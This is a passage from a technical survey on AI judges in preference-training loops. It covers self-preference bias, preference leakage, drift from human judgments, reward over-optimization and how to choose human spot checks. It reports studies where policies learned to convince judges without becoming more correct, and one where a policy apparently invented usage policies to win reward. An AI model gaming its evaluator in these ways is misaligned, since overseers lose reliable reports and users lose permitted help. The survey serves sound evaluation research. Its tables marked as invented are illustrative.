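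Not all newer models favour their own answers. For *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score 20 other models' answers to 100 requests, and treated answers within 0.25 points of each other on a ten-point scale as equal. LongCat-Flash-Chat picked its own answer in both presentation orders in 74.1% of these equal pairs. When neither answer was its own, it picked a designated answer in both orders 43.4% of the time, a difference of 30.7 percentage points. The same calculation gave −22.9 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Eight models significantly favoured their own answers, and nine significantly favoured other models' answers.

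The 43.4% baseline can't correct for a preference for long answers in a judge that itself writes long answers, although Yang and colleagues present it as a control for general preferences such as length. Either answer in a pair can be the designated one, so on average the baseline is half the share of pairs on which the judge was consistent. The definition of "equal" also depends on two models' scores, although it matched three experts' groupings on 79.8% of deliberately difficult pairs.

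Clear criteria don't prevent self-preference. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026), judges predicted whether programs would pass particular tests. GPT-5 wrongly passed its own failing code 20 times as often as it passed failing code from unrelated models, which means it correctly rejected at least 95% of the unrelated failures. The ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of four difficulty groups and zero in the easiest. However, those groups reflect average difficulty for 12 judges, and the cases GPT-5 had failed to solve may have been especially hard for it to check.

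On medical conversations with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 overrated its own answers by about 4.6 points out of 100, relative to a panel of models and after adjusting for its general leniency. Llama 4 Maverick underrated its own answers. Harmful self-preference is therefore most likely when a strong judge compares its own mistakes with correct work from another source, or when quality is partly a matter of taste. Because judges can err in either direction, the direction has to be measured for each one.

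### Why judges favour related answers

Judge prompts usually don't name the models that wrote the answers, so the preference has to come from the text itself.

A model may favour its own answers because it recognises its own writing, but the evidence is mixed. In 2024, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng reported a link between self-recognition and self-preference on news summaries. When Roytburg and colleagues reran that experiment with their correction, GPT-4 gave its own worse summaries about 18 to 23 points less support than other models' worse summaries. But Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference tracked self-recognition more closely than it tracked how predictable the text was.

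A judge may also favour its own or related answers because they are more familiar to it. Perplexity measures how surprising a text is to a model, and a model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for it. Wataoka and colleagues tested six older open models and found that four favoured low-perplexity answers more strongly than people did. For most of the six, whether the model had written the answer itself made little difference. In the four-family experiment, each word or word fragment of a related answer was on average about twice as probable to the judge as one in an unrelated answer. Adding this difference to the statistical model reduced the family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues caution that this doesn't establish a cause, since good writing may also be easier to predict.

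The best causal evidence concerns style, because researchers can change it while keeping the content nearly the same. Chen, Wang and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in one "attractive" style. The bias of the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, measured against a panel of models, fell from 18.7 points to 7.2. Rewriting the answers in a humorous style reduced Qwen2.5-7B's bias from 8.4 points to 5.9. Some bias remained each time, so style is probably only part of the explanation.

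The gap also shrinks when the models share training data. When the same researchers fine-tuned the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B on identical chat data, the gaps were 2.1 and 1.1 points, against 6.1 and 7.6 for the developers' own instruction-tuned versions. Presumably the two models had begun to write alike, so each had less reason to favour its own answers, though the preferences they shared could still differ from people's.

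### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour a model trained on its answers. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned separate copies of smaller models on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the fine-tuned models.

Their leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the rates from that teacher and a rival. A score of 23.6% could mean that the teacher gave its student a win rate of 61.8% and the rival gave it 38.2%. These are the averages over two benchmarks for Mistral 7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini:

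| How the student learned | Link between the judge and the source of the training data | Leakage score |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers | Same model | 23.6% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Source itself learned from the judge | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Same family and series | 8.9% |
| Fine-tuning on answers | Same family, different series | 2.8% |
| DPO on preference labels | Same model | 5.2% |
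| Examples in the prompt, no training | Same model | −2.7% |

The DPO row is closest to a preference loop, because there the large model only labelled pairs of answers the student had written. The effect was much smaller than with fine-tuning on answers, but it came from a single round. The score rose with the share of synthetic data, and no share was low enough to be safe. It also depended on the pair of teachers, and was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because those two judges had similar preferences. The score measures only disagreement between two judges, so it can't detect a bias they share.

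Self-recognition doesn't explain the leakage. When asked to identify their students' answers, the judges did no better than guessing, although a small text classifier could tell which of three teachers a student had learned from 82.4% of the time. In a later test, using a model to rewrite the answers without their stylistic habits cut the GPT–Gemini score from 17.5% to 9.0%, and removing formatting cut it to 9.8%. The students had evidently picked up habits that affected the verdict even though the judge couldn't identify whose answers they were.

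### How the bias enters a loop

The simplest way for self-preference to affect the labels is for the judge to score its own answers, as it did for some of the candidates in ActiveUltraFeedback. Like position bias, self-preference matters most when the acquisition rule pairs answers of similar quality.

Favouritism can also arise if developers first fine-tune the policy on the judge's answers, because every candidate the policy writes will then resemble the judge's writing to some degree. The policy writes both candidates in a comparison, so the judge can't favour one for its author, but it may still prefer the one closer to its own style. If the same judge compares the policy with unrelated models, it will also overstate the policy's progress.

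The selector can also learn the judge's preferred style from its labels. A rule such as DeltaUCB will then keep proposing answers in that style as likely winners. This is an inference from how the selector and judge work. Pombal and colleagues likewise expect self-preference to speed up the exploitation of a reward model, but leave testing this to future work.

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) tested a simpler loop, in which one model was both policy and judge on school maths problems. In three of five runs with Gemma 3 12B, the share of answers the judge accepted rose by 16 to 21 percentage points, while the share that were correct didn't change significantly. The policy had learned to write answers that also convinced a judge from another model family, so growing self-preference alone doesn't explain the rise. For two of those runs, the second judge, Qwen3-4B, accepted 62% and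 64% of the wrong answers, up from 35% before training.

*Pride and Prejudice* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), an older experiment, repeated the judging without any training. Models revised their own translations ten times and kept a revision only if they scored it higher. Compared with one human rater's scores for 50 translations, GPT-4 overrated its first drafts by 8.1 points on a 25-point scale and its final versions by 14.6. The human scores showed no measurable improvement. Without scores from an unrelated judge, it's unclear how much of this overrating was specific to GPT-4's own work. Neither experiment had a separate selector.

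### What reduces it

Only Li and colleagues have tested a set of remedies side by side on human labels. They used GPT-4 to judge pairs in which one answer came from a model, such as Vicuna, trained on GPT-family output. They measured error bias, which is the rate at which the judge wrongly picks the related answer minus the rate at which it wrongly picks the other. Before any remedy was applied, the error bias was 17.8 points.

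| Remedy | Evidence | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Exclude related candidates | Indirect: leakage fell from 23.6% for the same model to 2.8% for a distant relative | Can remove the best answers; many links are undisclosed |
| Use a judge from another family | Indirect: same-family judges added 6.7 points on average | May be less accurate, and may favour its own relatives |
| Use a panel from five families | Reduced self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' tests without eliminating it | Five judge calls per comparison |
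| Rewrite both answers in one style | Gap fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for Llama 3.1 8B, but paraphrasing left GPT-4's error bias at 18.7 | Two extra generations per comparison; may change the content |
| Hide authorship | Bias persists in judges that never see a name | Almost free |
| Add a debiasing prompt | Error bias of 18.3 points | Almost free |
| Reason before the verdict | Error bias of 15.6 points; mixed results elsewhere | Longer outputs |
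| Calibrate on held-out gold items | Error bias of 7.3 points | Needs human labels |

Hiding authorship is worth doing because it takes no extra effort, but it doesn't change the style of the answers. Reasoning is harder to recommend. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that it reduced harmful self-preference, but Roytburg and colleagues, using the correction for difficulty, found inconsistent results, with harmful self-preference increasing in some Qwen models. For maths and similar tasks, it is better to make the judge solve the problem before it sees the candidate answer. This reduced Qwen3-4B's acceptance of the convincing wrong answers from over 60% to 1% or less.

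For open-ended requests, the best default is a judge with no known link to the candidate models or the policy, provided it is about as accurate as the alternatives. If the only suitable judge is related to them, calibrating it on human-labelled gold items has the best supporting evidence, although that evidence comes from one older judge. Rewriting the answers is better kept for diagnosis, because labels on rewritten answers would describe texts that the policy never wrote.

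### An auditor's test

The auditor first lists every known link between the judge and each of the candidate models, the policy and the selector, including any training data that the judge's family produced. The auditor then samples selected comparisons in which only one answer comes from a related model. The judge and several similarly accurate control judges from unrelated families label each comparison with the answers in both orders, without seeing the models' names. Members of the target population label the same comparisons.

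*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judge models, uses a suitable measure:

self-preference = (judge's rate − people's rate) − (control judges' rate − people's rate)

Each rate is the share of comparisons in which the related answer wins. If everyone labels the same comparisons, people's rate cancels out, so the auditor can run a first screening without human labels. The labels are still necessary to find out which side is wrong:

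| Judge | Control judges | People | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 61% | 50% | 50% | The judge favours related answers | Change the judge or the candidates |
| 61% | 50% | 61% | The control judges underrate these answers | Keep the judge |
| 61% | 61% | 50% | All the judges overrate these answers | Use human labels, since another judge would probably repeat the error |

If the judge and a control disagree on 30% of 400 comparisons, the margin of error for the difference between their rates is about 5 points. Four hundred comparisons are therefore enough to detect an effect of 6.7 points, but detecting one of 3.4 points would take at least 1,000. Yang and colleagues assume three annotators per comparison, two to three minutes per label and $25 an hour. On those assumptions, human labels for 400 comparisons would cost $1,000 to $1,500.

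When the first pattern appears, the auditor should take the comparisons in which people rejected the related answer and swap that answer for one from an unrelated model that people also rejected. If the judge is wrong just as often, the comparisons are too hard for it, and it needs more evidence or should be replaced with a stronger judge. If it is wrong less often, authorship or style is affecting its verdicts, and rewriting both answers in the same style can show which features matter.

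The same calculation can be applied to the selector by using its predicted winners in place of the judge's verdicts. Running it before and after the selector trains on the judge's labels shows whether the preference has passed to the selector. The auditor should also record how often the acquisition rule picks related answers, because a selector that has learned the judge's style may propose them more often even if its overall accuracy hasn't changed.

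## Measuring drift from human judgments over repeated rounds

The tests for shared errors and self-preference measure a judge at one point in training. A judge that does well on them can be unreliable a few rounds later, because the policy learns what the judge rewards and the selector builds new comparisons from the policy's new answers. Drift is the resulting growth in the gap between what the loop rewards and what the target population prefers.

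### Constant error and drift

Suppose a judge picks the wrong answer in 10% of ordinary comparisons and in 40% of comparisons where one answer sounds more certain than its evidence allows. If overconfident answers appear in 10% of comparisons, the judge's overall error rate is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. If training makes them appear in 50% of comparisons, the error rate rises to 25%, although the judge hasn't changed. A judge that was wrong in 13% of both kinds of comparison would have stayed at 13%.

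*PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for a fixed judge's loss of agreement with people. It covers deployed judges, where the cases they judge change when users or company policies change. In a preference loop, training changes the cases and tends to produce more of the answers that the judge overrates.

A constant error rate can also produce drift if the errors have the same bias. If the 13% of labels that are wrong all favour longer answers, each round moves the policy further toward longer answers, and people may like the results less and less even though the judge's error rate doesn't change. Auditors therefore have to track the policy as well as the judge.

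### One cycle of the feedback

In the example of overconfident answers, one round of the loop could go like this:

1. The policy writes several answers to each prompt, and a few of them overstate their evidence.
2. The selector has seen few such answers, so it is uncertain about them. An uncertainty-based rule picks them more often than their share of the pool.
3. The judge prefers the overconfident answer too often.
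4. The selector trains on these labels and gives confident wording a higher score. An uncertainty-based rule then picks fewer pairs that set a confident answer against a cautious one, while a large-gap rule such as DeltaUCB picks more.
5. The policy trains on the labels and writes more overconfident answers, which enter the next round's pool.

In the next round, the selector has to score some answers that are more overconfident than any in its earlier training data. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) call a reward model in this position "stale" in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. New labels from the judge can fix this staleness, but not the judge's own preference for confident answers.

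After enough rounds, nearly every answer may be overconfident. The two answers in a pair then rarely differ in overconfidence, so the judge's rate of agreement with people on new pairs may recover to its starting level even though the policy is worse.

### What to measure each round

A developer can track both the judge and the policy with five kinds of measurement:

1. Before training, draw comparisons from the starting pool and have at least three members of the target population label each one. Keep this fixed test set out of training, and run the judge and the selector on it every round.
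2. Each round, collect human labels on new comparisons between the current policy's answers. Draw some at random from the pool and some from the batch that the selector picked.
3. Each round, pair the current policy's answers with the starting policy's answers to the same prompts, and ask both the judge and people which are better.
4. Have several people label every comparison without seeing the judge's verdict or the round number. Calculate how often the judge agrees with one randomly chosen person, and how often two people agree with each other.
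5. Mix in some comparisons from earlier rounds, to check whether people's own standards have changed.

Invented results for six rounds could look like this:

| | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge agrees with a person, fixed set | 74% | 74% | 74% |
| Judge agrees with a person, new comparisons | 74% | 69% | 62% |
| Two people agree, new comparisons | 75% | 72% | 70% |
| Current policy beats starting policy, according to the judge | 58% | 72% | 85% |
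| Current policy beats starting policy, according to people | 57% | 64% | 60% |

A frozen judge gives the same verdicts on the same comparisons, apart from random variation, so the fixed set doesn't reveal the drift. The set still shows when a provider has changed the model behind the judge, and when retraining has made the selector worse at comparisons it used to get right.

The judge's agreement with people on new comparisons fell by 12 points. Agreement between people fell by 5 points, perhaps because the policy's answers had become closer in quality, which makes the comparisons harder for everyone. The other 7 points suggest that the judge became a worse substitute for a person. In the last two rows, which matter most to the developer, the gap between the judge's win rate and people's grew from 1 point to 25, and people liked the policy from round 6 less than the one from round 3.

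A judge's agreement with people means little unless we know how well people agree with one another. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026), three researchers rated how harmful 150 answers from 11 models were. They compared each rater in turn, and then the judge, with the average of the other two raters. On Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance agreement, people scored 0.807 and the judge 0.786. The judge was nearly as consistent with the researchers as they were with one another. But a single figure for all the answers can't show whether agreement fell during training, and three researchers may not represent a wider population.

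People's standards can also change during a long project. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* that voters on Chatbot Arena became more likely to call both answers bad, even when the same voters judged the same pair of models. Their choices between two answers remained stable, which is a good reason to ask for comparisons rather than scores.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that people's ratings rose between two waves of evaluation. The researchers tuned a model evaluator to the first wave of human ratings, and the AI-generated research ideas in the second wave scored 0.29 points higher. But an unchanged control idea, rated in both waves, gained 0.44 points. After adjusting for this, the researchers estimated that the AI-generated ideas had dropped by 0.16 points, with a 95% interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Without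 the control idea, the change in the raters would have looked like an improvement in the model.

*Designing Reliable LLM-as-a-Judge Measurement Systems for Multi-Turn Business Agents* (2026) describes a deployed system with many of these parts. The judge and a person label each sampled conversation independently, and the system uses the results to renew the reference set. When agreement falls too far, the operators investigate both the judge and the human raters.

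Developers who borrow this design for a preference loop should measure drift against the first person's independent labels rather than the final labels. When the judge and the first person agree, their shared label becomes final. When they disagree, a second reviewer sees both labels and the judge's reasoning before deciding. The judge's agreement with the final labels is therefore always at least as high as its agreement with the first person's labels.

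### When a judge can stand in for a person

Comparing the judge with people requires a decision rule, and researchers have proposed several. The Alternative Annotator Test (ALT-TEST) leaves out each human annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as that person did. The Statistical Turing Test checks whether a panel that includes the judge is statistically equivalent to an all-human panel. It can reject a judge for agreeing with people more than they agree with each other. Both tests require the same people to label every item, which is hard to arrange when many annotators each supply only a few preference labels.

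Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, removed that requirement. Their test works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, with repeats allowed, and at least three human labels for each.
2. Make a copy in which the judge's label replaces one randomly chosen human label per item.
3. Calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the all-human labels and for the mixed labels.
4. Subtract the first from the second and add a margin for an acceptable loss.
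5. Repeat this many times. The judge passes if the result is above zero in at least 95% of the repeats.

For panels of the size the researchers used to calibrate the test, the default margin is 10% of the human disagreement. If human agreement is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and the margin is 0.06, so agreement in the mixed panel must reliably stay above 0.34.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. With a standard prompt that asked for reasoning, judges passed in 71 of 201 judge-dataset combinations (35%). With the best of several prompts for each judge, they passed in 95 (47%), though some of that increase may come from having more attempts. About 100 items were often sufficient. The result depended mainly on the task, so passing on one kind of comparison is weak evidence of passing on another.

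For the same reason, a pass in round 1 doesn't show that the judge would pass in round 6, so the developer has to repeat the test on new comparisons. The developer should also look at the agreement figures, as well as the pass or fail result. If the policy's answers become more alike and human agreement falls from 0.40 to 0.25, the margin grows from 0.06 to 0.075, so the test allows a larger loss just when the judge may be getting worse. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

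These tests are also narrower in scope than a preference loop, because they replace one human label in a panel, whereas the loop uses the judge's label alone, thousands of times. A judge can pass while disagreeing with a minority of the target population, because the tests compare it with a typical annotator. Passing is a sensible minimum for a judge, but the developer still needs the human comparison between the current policy and the starting one.

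### Over-optimization against a reference reward

Researchers first measured drift in simulations where a large reward model, called the gold model, stood in for people. A smaller reward model learned from the gold model's labels, and a policy then trained on the smaller model's scores. Over-optimization here means the smaller model's scores keep rising while the gold model's scores fall.

The early results are now history, but later work still builds on them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) that the gold reward followed a simple curve under reinforcement learning:

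R(d) = d × (α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the smaller reward model's size and training data. The gold reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1), where the slope is zero. With α = 1 and β = 0.4, it peaks at 1.79 when d is 4.5 and falls back to zero when d is 12.2. In general, it returns to zero when d is about 2.7 times its value at the peak.

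Larger policies over-optimized by about the same amount as smaller ones. Penalizing the policy for moving away from the starting model didn't measurably improve the gold reward it reached at a given distance from that model.

Over-optimization also occurs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fit policies trained with DPO and similar methods, with GPT-4 win rates in place of the gold reward. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce over-optimization and may have made it worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that earlier work often took the reward model as given, without examining how far a policy can safely move for a certain amount of preference data. Developers who train in repeated rounds need to know this limit because each round adds data and moves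 the policy.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) measured over-optimization across four rounds. In each round, a 7-billion-parameter gold model labelled the current policy's answers to 1,000 instructions. They trained a new 70-million-parameter reward model on these labels, then trained the policy on the reward model's scores. In the first round, the gold reward turned negative once the KL divergence passed about 200, but by the fourth round it stayed positive even at high divergence.

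The best version retrained the reward model on the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from its original weights each time. Gains shrank after three rounds, and some over-optimization remained in every version. When the policy instead continued from the previous round's weights, it over-optimized again in the second round and never recovered. Its average gold reward did not rise above zero in the third or fourth round.

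This is encouraging evidence that repeated labelling reduces staleness. But the gold model both supplied the labels and measured the result, so the labels were right by definition. Retraining brought the reward model closer to its labeller, which helps only to the extent that the labeller agrees with people.

Liu and colleagues found that larger non-reasoning judges only delayed the fall in their policies' scores from the reference judge, gpt-oss-120b. A judge's agreement with gpt-oss-120b on a fixed test set was almost no help in predicting this fall. Two versions of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge scored 85.9 and 85.1 for agreement, where 100 is perfect. Policies trained with the first received high scores from gpt-oss-120b, but the scores of those trained with the second fell, as they had with the non-reasoning judges. The high-scoring policies improved slowly for 700 to 1,000 training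 steps and then rapidly, apparently once they had found a strategy such as inventing usage policies, so an audit at step 600 could easily have missed the strategy.

### Repeated training with AI feedback

The best-known comparison of AI and human labels, by Lee and colleagues, is also old now, but people scored the results. On summaries, policies trained on labels from Google's PaLM 2 beat a fine-tuned baseline in 71% of comparisons, and policies trained on human labels beat it in 73%. On helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When compared directly with the policies trained on human labels, the AI-trained policies won 50% of the time on summaries and 52% on dialogue, neither significantly different from a tie. In a third task, people rated 88% of the AI-trained policy's answers as harmless, against 76% for the policy trained on human labels and 64% for the baseline.

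These are good results for AI labels, but they provide little evidence about drift. The comparisons came from existing datasets and the reward models were trained only once, so no judge had to label the answers of a policy that its own labels had already shaped. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a later statistical review, lists bias, overconfidence and distribution shift in the judge as continuing concerns. Lambert's textbook of the same name (2025) says that researchers haven't fully established where AI feedback works better than human data.

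In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Yuan, Pang and colleagues used Llama 2 70B as both policy and judge, training it for three rounds on its own judgments. They reported that it improved at both following instructions and judging, and that it scored higher than Claude 2 and an early GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as a baseline. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, adjusted for answer length, was 26.9% after the first round, then 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%, so progress had nearly stopped by the fourth round. Another model decides the wins on AlpacaEval 2, so we can't tell from these figures whether people saw the same improvement or had already begun to think less of the answers.

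In *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025), a model that judges image-and-text answers apparently improved over four rounds of training on its own labels. Its benchmark scores rose by about 10% in the first round and 3% in each later one. In a blind manual check of 20 examples, the later versions reasoned better in 55% of cases and the early ones in 10%. This is some evidence that training a model on its own labels doesn't always make it worse. But the experiment trained only the judge, with no policy learning to exploit it.

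A rising score on new prompts is limited evidence that a policy still matches human judgments. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) reports that rewards rose on held-out prompts as well as on training prompts, which makes it unlikely that the policy had merely memorized good answers. But the same judge scored both sets, so a trick that earned undeserved rewards on one would probably work on the other. The paper acknowledges that it has no independent measurements of agreement with people yet.

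### Human agreement by round

Long, Fu and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct evidence in *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization*. They trained a health coach in motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a client's own reasons to change. A second model played the client and learned to make the coach's job harder. In each round, GPT-5.4-mini scored the coach's candidate replies on three criteria, and the coach trained on pairs in which one reply scored at least as well as the other on every criterion and better on at least one.

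After training, a human expert labelled 20 pairs from each of four rounds without seeing the judge's choices or the round numbers. The last column gives the judge's average score, on a five-point scale, for the coach when tested with a fixed simulated client.

| Round | Expert agreed with the judge | Judge's score for the coach |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 of 20 (90%) | 2.95 |
| 6 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 3.22 |
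| 9 | 13 of 20 (65%) | 3.56 |
| 12 | 15 of 20 (75%) | 4.25 |

This looks like drift, because the judge's scores rise as its agreement with the expert falls. But the samples are very small. If the true agreement rate hadn't changed, a difference at least as large as the one between rounds 3 and 9 would occur about 13% of the time.

Long and colleagues attribute the decline to better coaching. Early pairs often contained one clear mistake, while later ones differed in subtler ways. This explanation is plausible, but testing it would have required a second expert, to see whether people also agreed with each other less. The 20 pairs had the largest score gaps in each round, so agreement on the rest of the training data may have been lower. The judge's scores also reflected how the simulated conversation continued after each reply, which the expert couldn't see, so some disagreements may not be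 errors.

The expert also didn't compare the final coach with the early one. The study therefore suggests that agreement can fall by 15 to 25 points within a dozen rounds, but it can't show how much of the fall is drift or whether the coach became worse for people. Even so, the check was well worth the 80 labels it required.

### Who chose, labelled and scored

The studies involve people at different stages. The last column shows whether the policy's new answers were labelled or scored during training. The feedback cycle can occur only if they were.

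| Study | Who chose the comparisons | Who labelled them | Who scored the result | New policy answers during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melo and colleagues | Reward-model ensemble | People | Human labels | No |
| Du and colleagues | Design algorithm | Judge models and people | Human votes | No |
| Lee and colleagues | No selector | PaLM 2 | People | No |
| Melikidze and colleagues | Reward-model ensemble | Qwen 3 judge | Benchmarks, one with a model judge | No |
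| Wolf and colleagues | No selector | Gold reward model | Same gold model | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues | No selector | Fine-tuned Qwen 3 judges | gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1 | Yes |
| Yuan and colleagues | The policy's own scores | The policy | AlpacaEval 2's model judge | Yes |
| Muldrew and colleagues | The policy's entropy and implicit reward | GPT-4 | GPT-4 | Yes |
| Asghari and colleagues | Selector model | Simulator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Same simulator | Yes |
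| Long and colleagues | GPT-5.4-mini's scores | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, with 80 pairs checked by an expert | Yes |

Models did all three jobs in the last four rows of the table, apart from the expert's check, and in Long and colleagues' study one model did all three. The three studies in the table with human scores or votes all used comparisons from existing datasets, so their policies could not learn to exploit a judge over several rounds.

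None of these studies isolates the effect of automated selection on drift from human judgments. Long and colleagues had no arm with random selection, and Wolf and colleagues had no selector. An uncertainty-based rule might reduce drift by sending the judge unusual answers before the policy has learned to produce many of them, or it might increase drift by concentrating the labels where the judge is least reliable.

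### An experiment that would isolate selection

The experiment needs four versions of the same loop, one for each combination of automated or random selection with model or human labels. All four should start from the same policy and use the same prompts and number of labels per round, for at least five rounds. In every round, people and the judge both compare each version's current policy with the starting one, including the two versions trained on human labels.

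The outcome is the judge's win rate minus people's. Invented results after the last round might be:

| | Random selection | Automated selection | Effect of selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 4 points | 5 points | +1 |
| Model labels | 11 points | 18 points | +7 |

In this example, automated selection adds 7 points of drift when a model labels the comparisons and 1 point when people do. The 6-point difference comes from combining an automated selector with an automated judge. Researchers who tested only the conditions in the bottom row would attribute all 7 points to the combination.

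Automated selection may also train the policy faster, and a policy that has moved further from its starting point has had more opportunity to over-optimize. The researchers should therefore compare the versions at equal KL divergence from the starting policy as well as after equal numbers of rounds. They should also run each version with several random seeds, because separate runs can over-optimize in different ways.

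Cost probably explains why this experiment is missing. With three seeds, five rounds and 1,000 training labels per round, the two versions with human labels would need 30,000 labels. Having three people judge 200 comparisons per round for all 12 runs would take another 36,000. At Lambert's estimate of $1 to $10 or more per label, the total is at least $66,000 and could exceed $660,000.

A cheaper first step would be to replace the human raters with a gold reward model and build the judge by adding a known bias to the gold model's scores. Researchers could then test many selection rules to see which ones amplify the bias. They would still need the full experiment to measure the size of the effect with real people.

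## Deciding which comparisons people should check

When the judge labels thousands of comparisons in each round, developers can usually afford human labels for only a few hundred of them. They use these labels as spot checks to test or correct the judge. Which comparisons they choose matters because some ways of choosing will always miss certain errors, however many comparisons people check.

Spot checks can correct wrong labels. They can also show that the judge mislabels a whole kind of comparison, which the developer can then fix with a better rubric, a different judge or more human labels for that kind. Choosing the checks that would correct the most labels is often a poor way to discover errors that the selector and judge share.

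### Five hundred checks on the same 10,000 comparisons

In the earlier example with an error correlation of 0.5, the judge labels all 10,000 comparisons and gets 1,500 wrong. The selector is also wrong on 1,014 of those 1,500. The two models disagree on 1,472 comparisons, which include the judge's other 486 errors. Suppose the developer can pay for 500 human labels, which are always right.

| Where the 500 checks go | Judge errors found | Of these, shared with the selector |
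|---|---|---|
| Random comparisons | 75 | 51 |
| Disagreements only | 165 | 0 |
| Agreements only | 59 | 59 |
| Half disagreements, half agreements | 112 | 30 |

About a third of the disagreements are judge errors, so checking disagreements repairs more than twice as many labels as a random audit does. But a developer who checked all 1,472 of them would still leave all 1,014 shared errors in the training data.

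The even split repairs about 50% more labels than the random audit but finds fewer shared errors, because it puts only 250 checks on comparisons where the models agree, while about 426 of the 500 random checks fall there. The split is a reasonable compromise for cleaning up labels, but a developer who mainly wants to find shared errors would do better with a random sample.

None of these options directly corrects many of the errors. Correcting 165 labels lowers the error rate of the judge's labels from 15% to 13.4%. The checks are therefore most useful when the errors they find follow a pattern that the developer can correct across the whole pool.

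### Random audits

In a random audit, the developer gives every comparison in the pool the same chance of selection and asks people to label the sample without seeing either model's choice. The audit finds each kind of error in proportion to how often it occurs, including errors from blind spots that both models share. The error rate in the sample directly estimates the rate for the whole pool, whereas the rate from targeted checks must be corrected first.

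A random sample of 500 comparisons can miss rare errors. A kind of comparison that makes up 1% of the pool gets about five checks, which is too few to show a pattern, and a kind that makes up 0.2% has a 37% chance of not appearing at all. Missing these errors matters mainly because they may not stay rare. If the policy starts producing a rare kind of response that the judge wrongly rewards, training will make it common within a few rounds.

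### The selector's most uncertain comparisons

The developer can rank the pool of comparisons by the selector's epistemic uncertainty and send the most uncertain ones to people. An uncertainty-based acquisition rule already picks these comparisons for the judge, so only the labeler changes. The best evidence for having people label them is that Melo and colleagues needed fewer human labels when they chose uncertain and varied comparisons.

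The checks find more judge errors when the judge repeats more of the selector's mistakes. Suppose the selector is wrong on 40% of its 500 most uncertain comparisons. If the judge repeats 51% of those errors, its average in the example, and errs at its usual rate on the comparisons the selector gets right, the checks find about 120 judge errors, 101 of them shared. The random audit would find fewer judge errors and fewer shared ones. But judges may repeat uncertain errors less often than confident ones, as they did for one of Rao and Callison-Burch's models. If the judge repeats only 30% of the uncertain errors, the checks find about 78 judge errors, hardly more than the random audit's 75.

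Placing checks this way misses all of the selector's confident errors and uses many checks on near-ties. If people split 55 to 45 on a comparison, one person's label contradicts the majority 45% of the time, so each near-tie needs several labels before it can count as evidence for or against the judge.

### Disagreements between the selector and the judge

To check disagreements, the developer has the judge label the whole pool, including comparisons the acquisition rule would skip. People then review the comparisons where the judge and the selector pick different answers.

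A third model can also look for likely errors. In *ACT as Human*, Lin, Shi and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o sort images and texts into categories, and used another model to estimate the probability that each label was wrong. People would then review the most doubtful labels. The best critic was usually a different model from the labeller, although GPT-4o was nearly as good at checking its own labels on most datasets. With 10% to 34% of the labels corrected, and a training loss adapted to the mixture of human and machine labels, models came within 2 points of the accuracy achieved with full human labelling on five of six datasets. These tasks all had fixed categories, and Lin and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended tasks.

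*RLTHF* applies a similar idea to preferences. Its name stands for reinforcement learning from targeted human feedback. The procedure of Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, works like this:

1. GPT-4o labels every comparison.
2. A reward model trains on these labels and then scores the same comparisons. The score of the answer that GPT-4o chose, minus the score of the other, shows how strongly the reward model supports the label.
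3. Labels with strong support stay in the dataset. The method flips labels that the reward model strongly opposes without asking anyone.
4. People label some of the comparisons that the reward model opposes less strongly.
5. A new reward model trains on the human labels, with each one repeated four times, and on the well-supported GPT-4o labels. It leaves out many of the doubtful labels in between.

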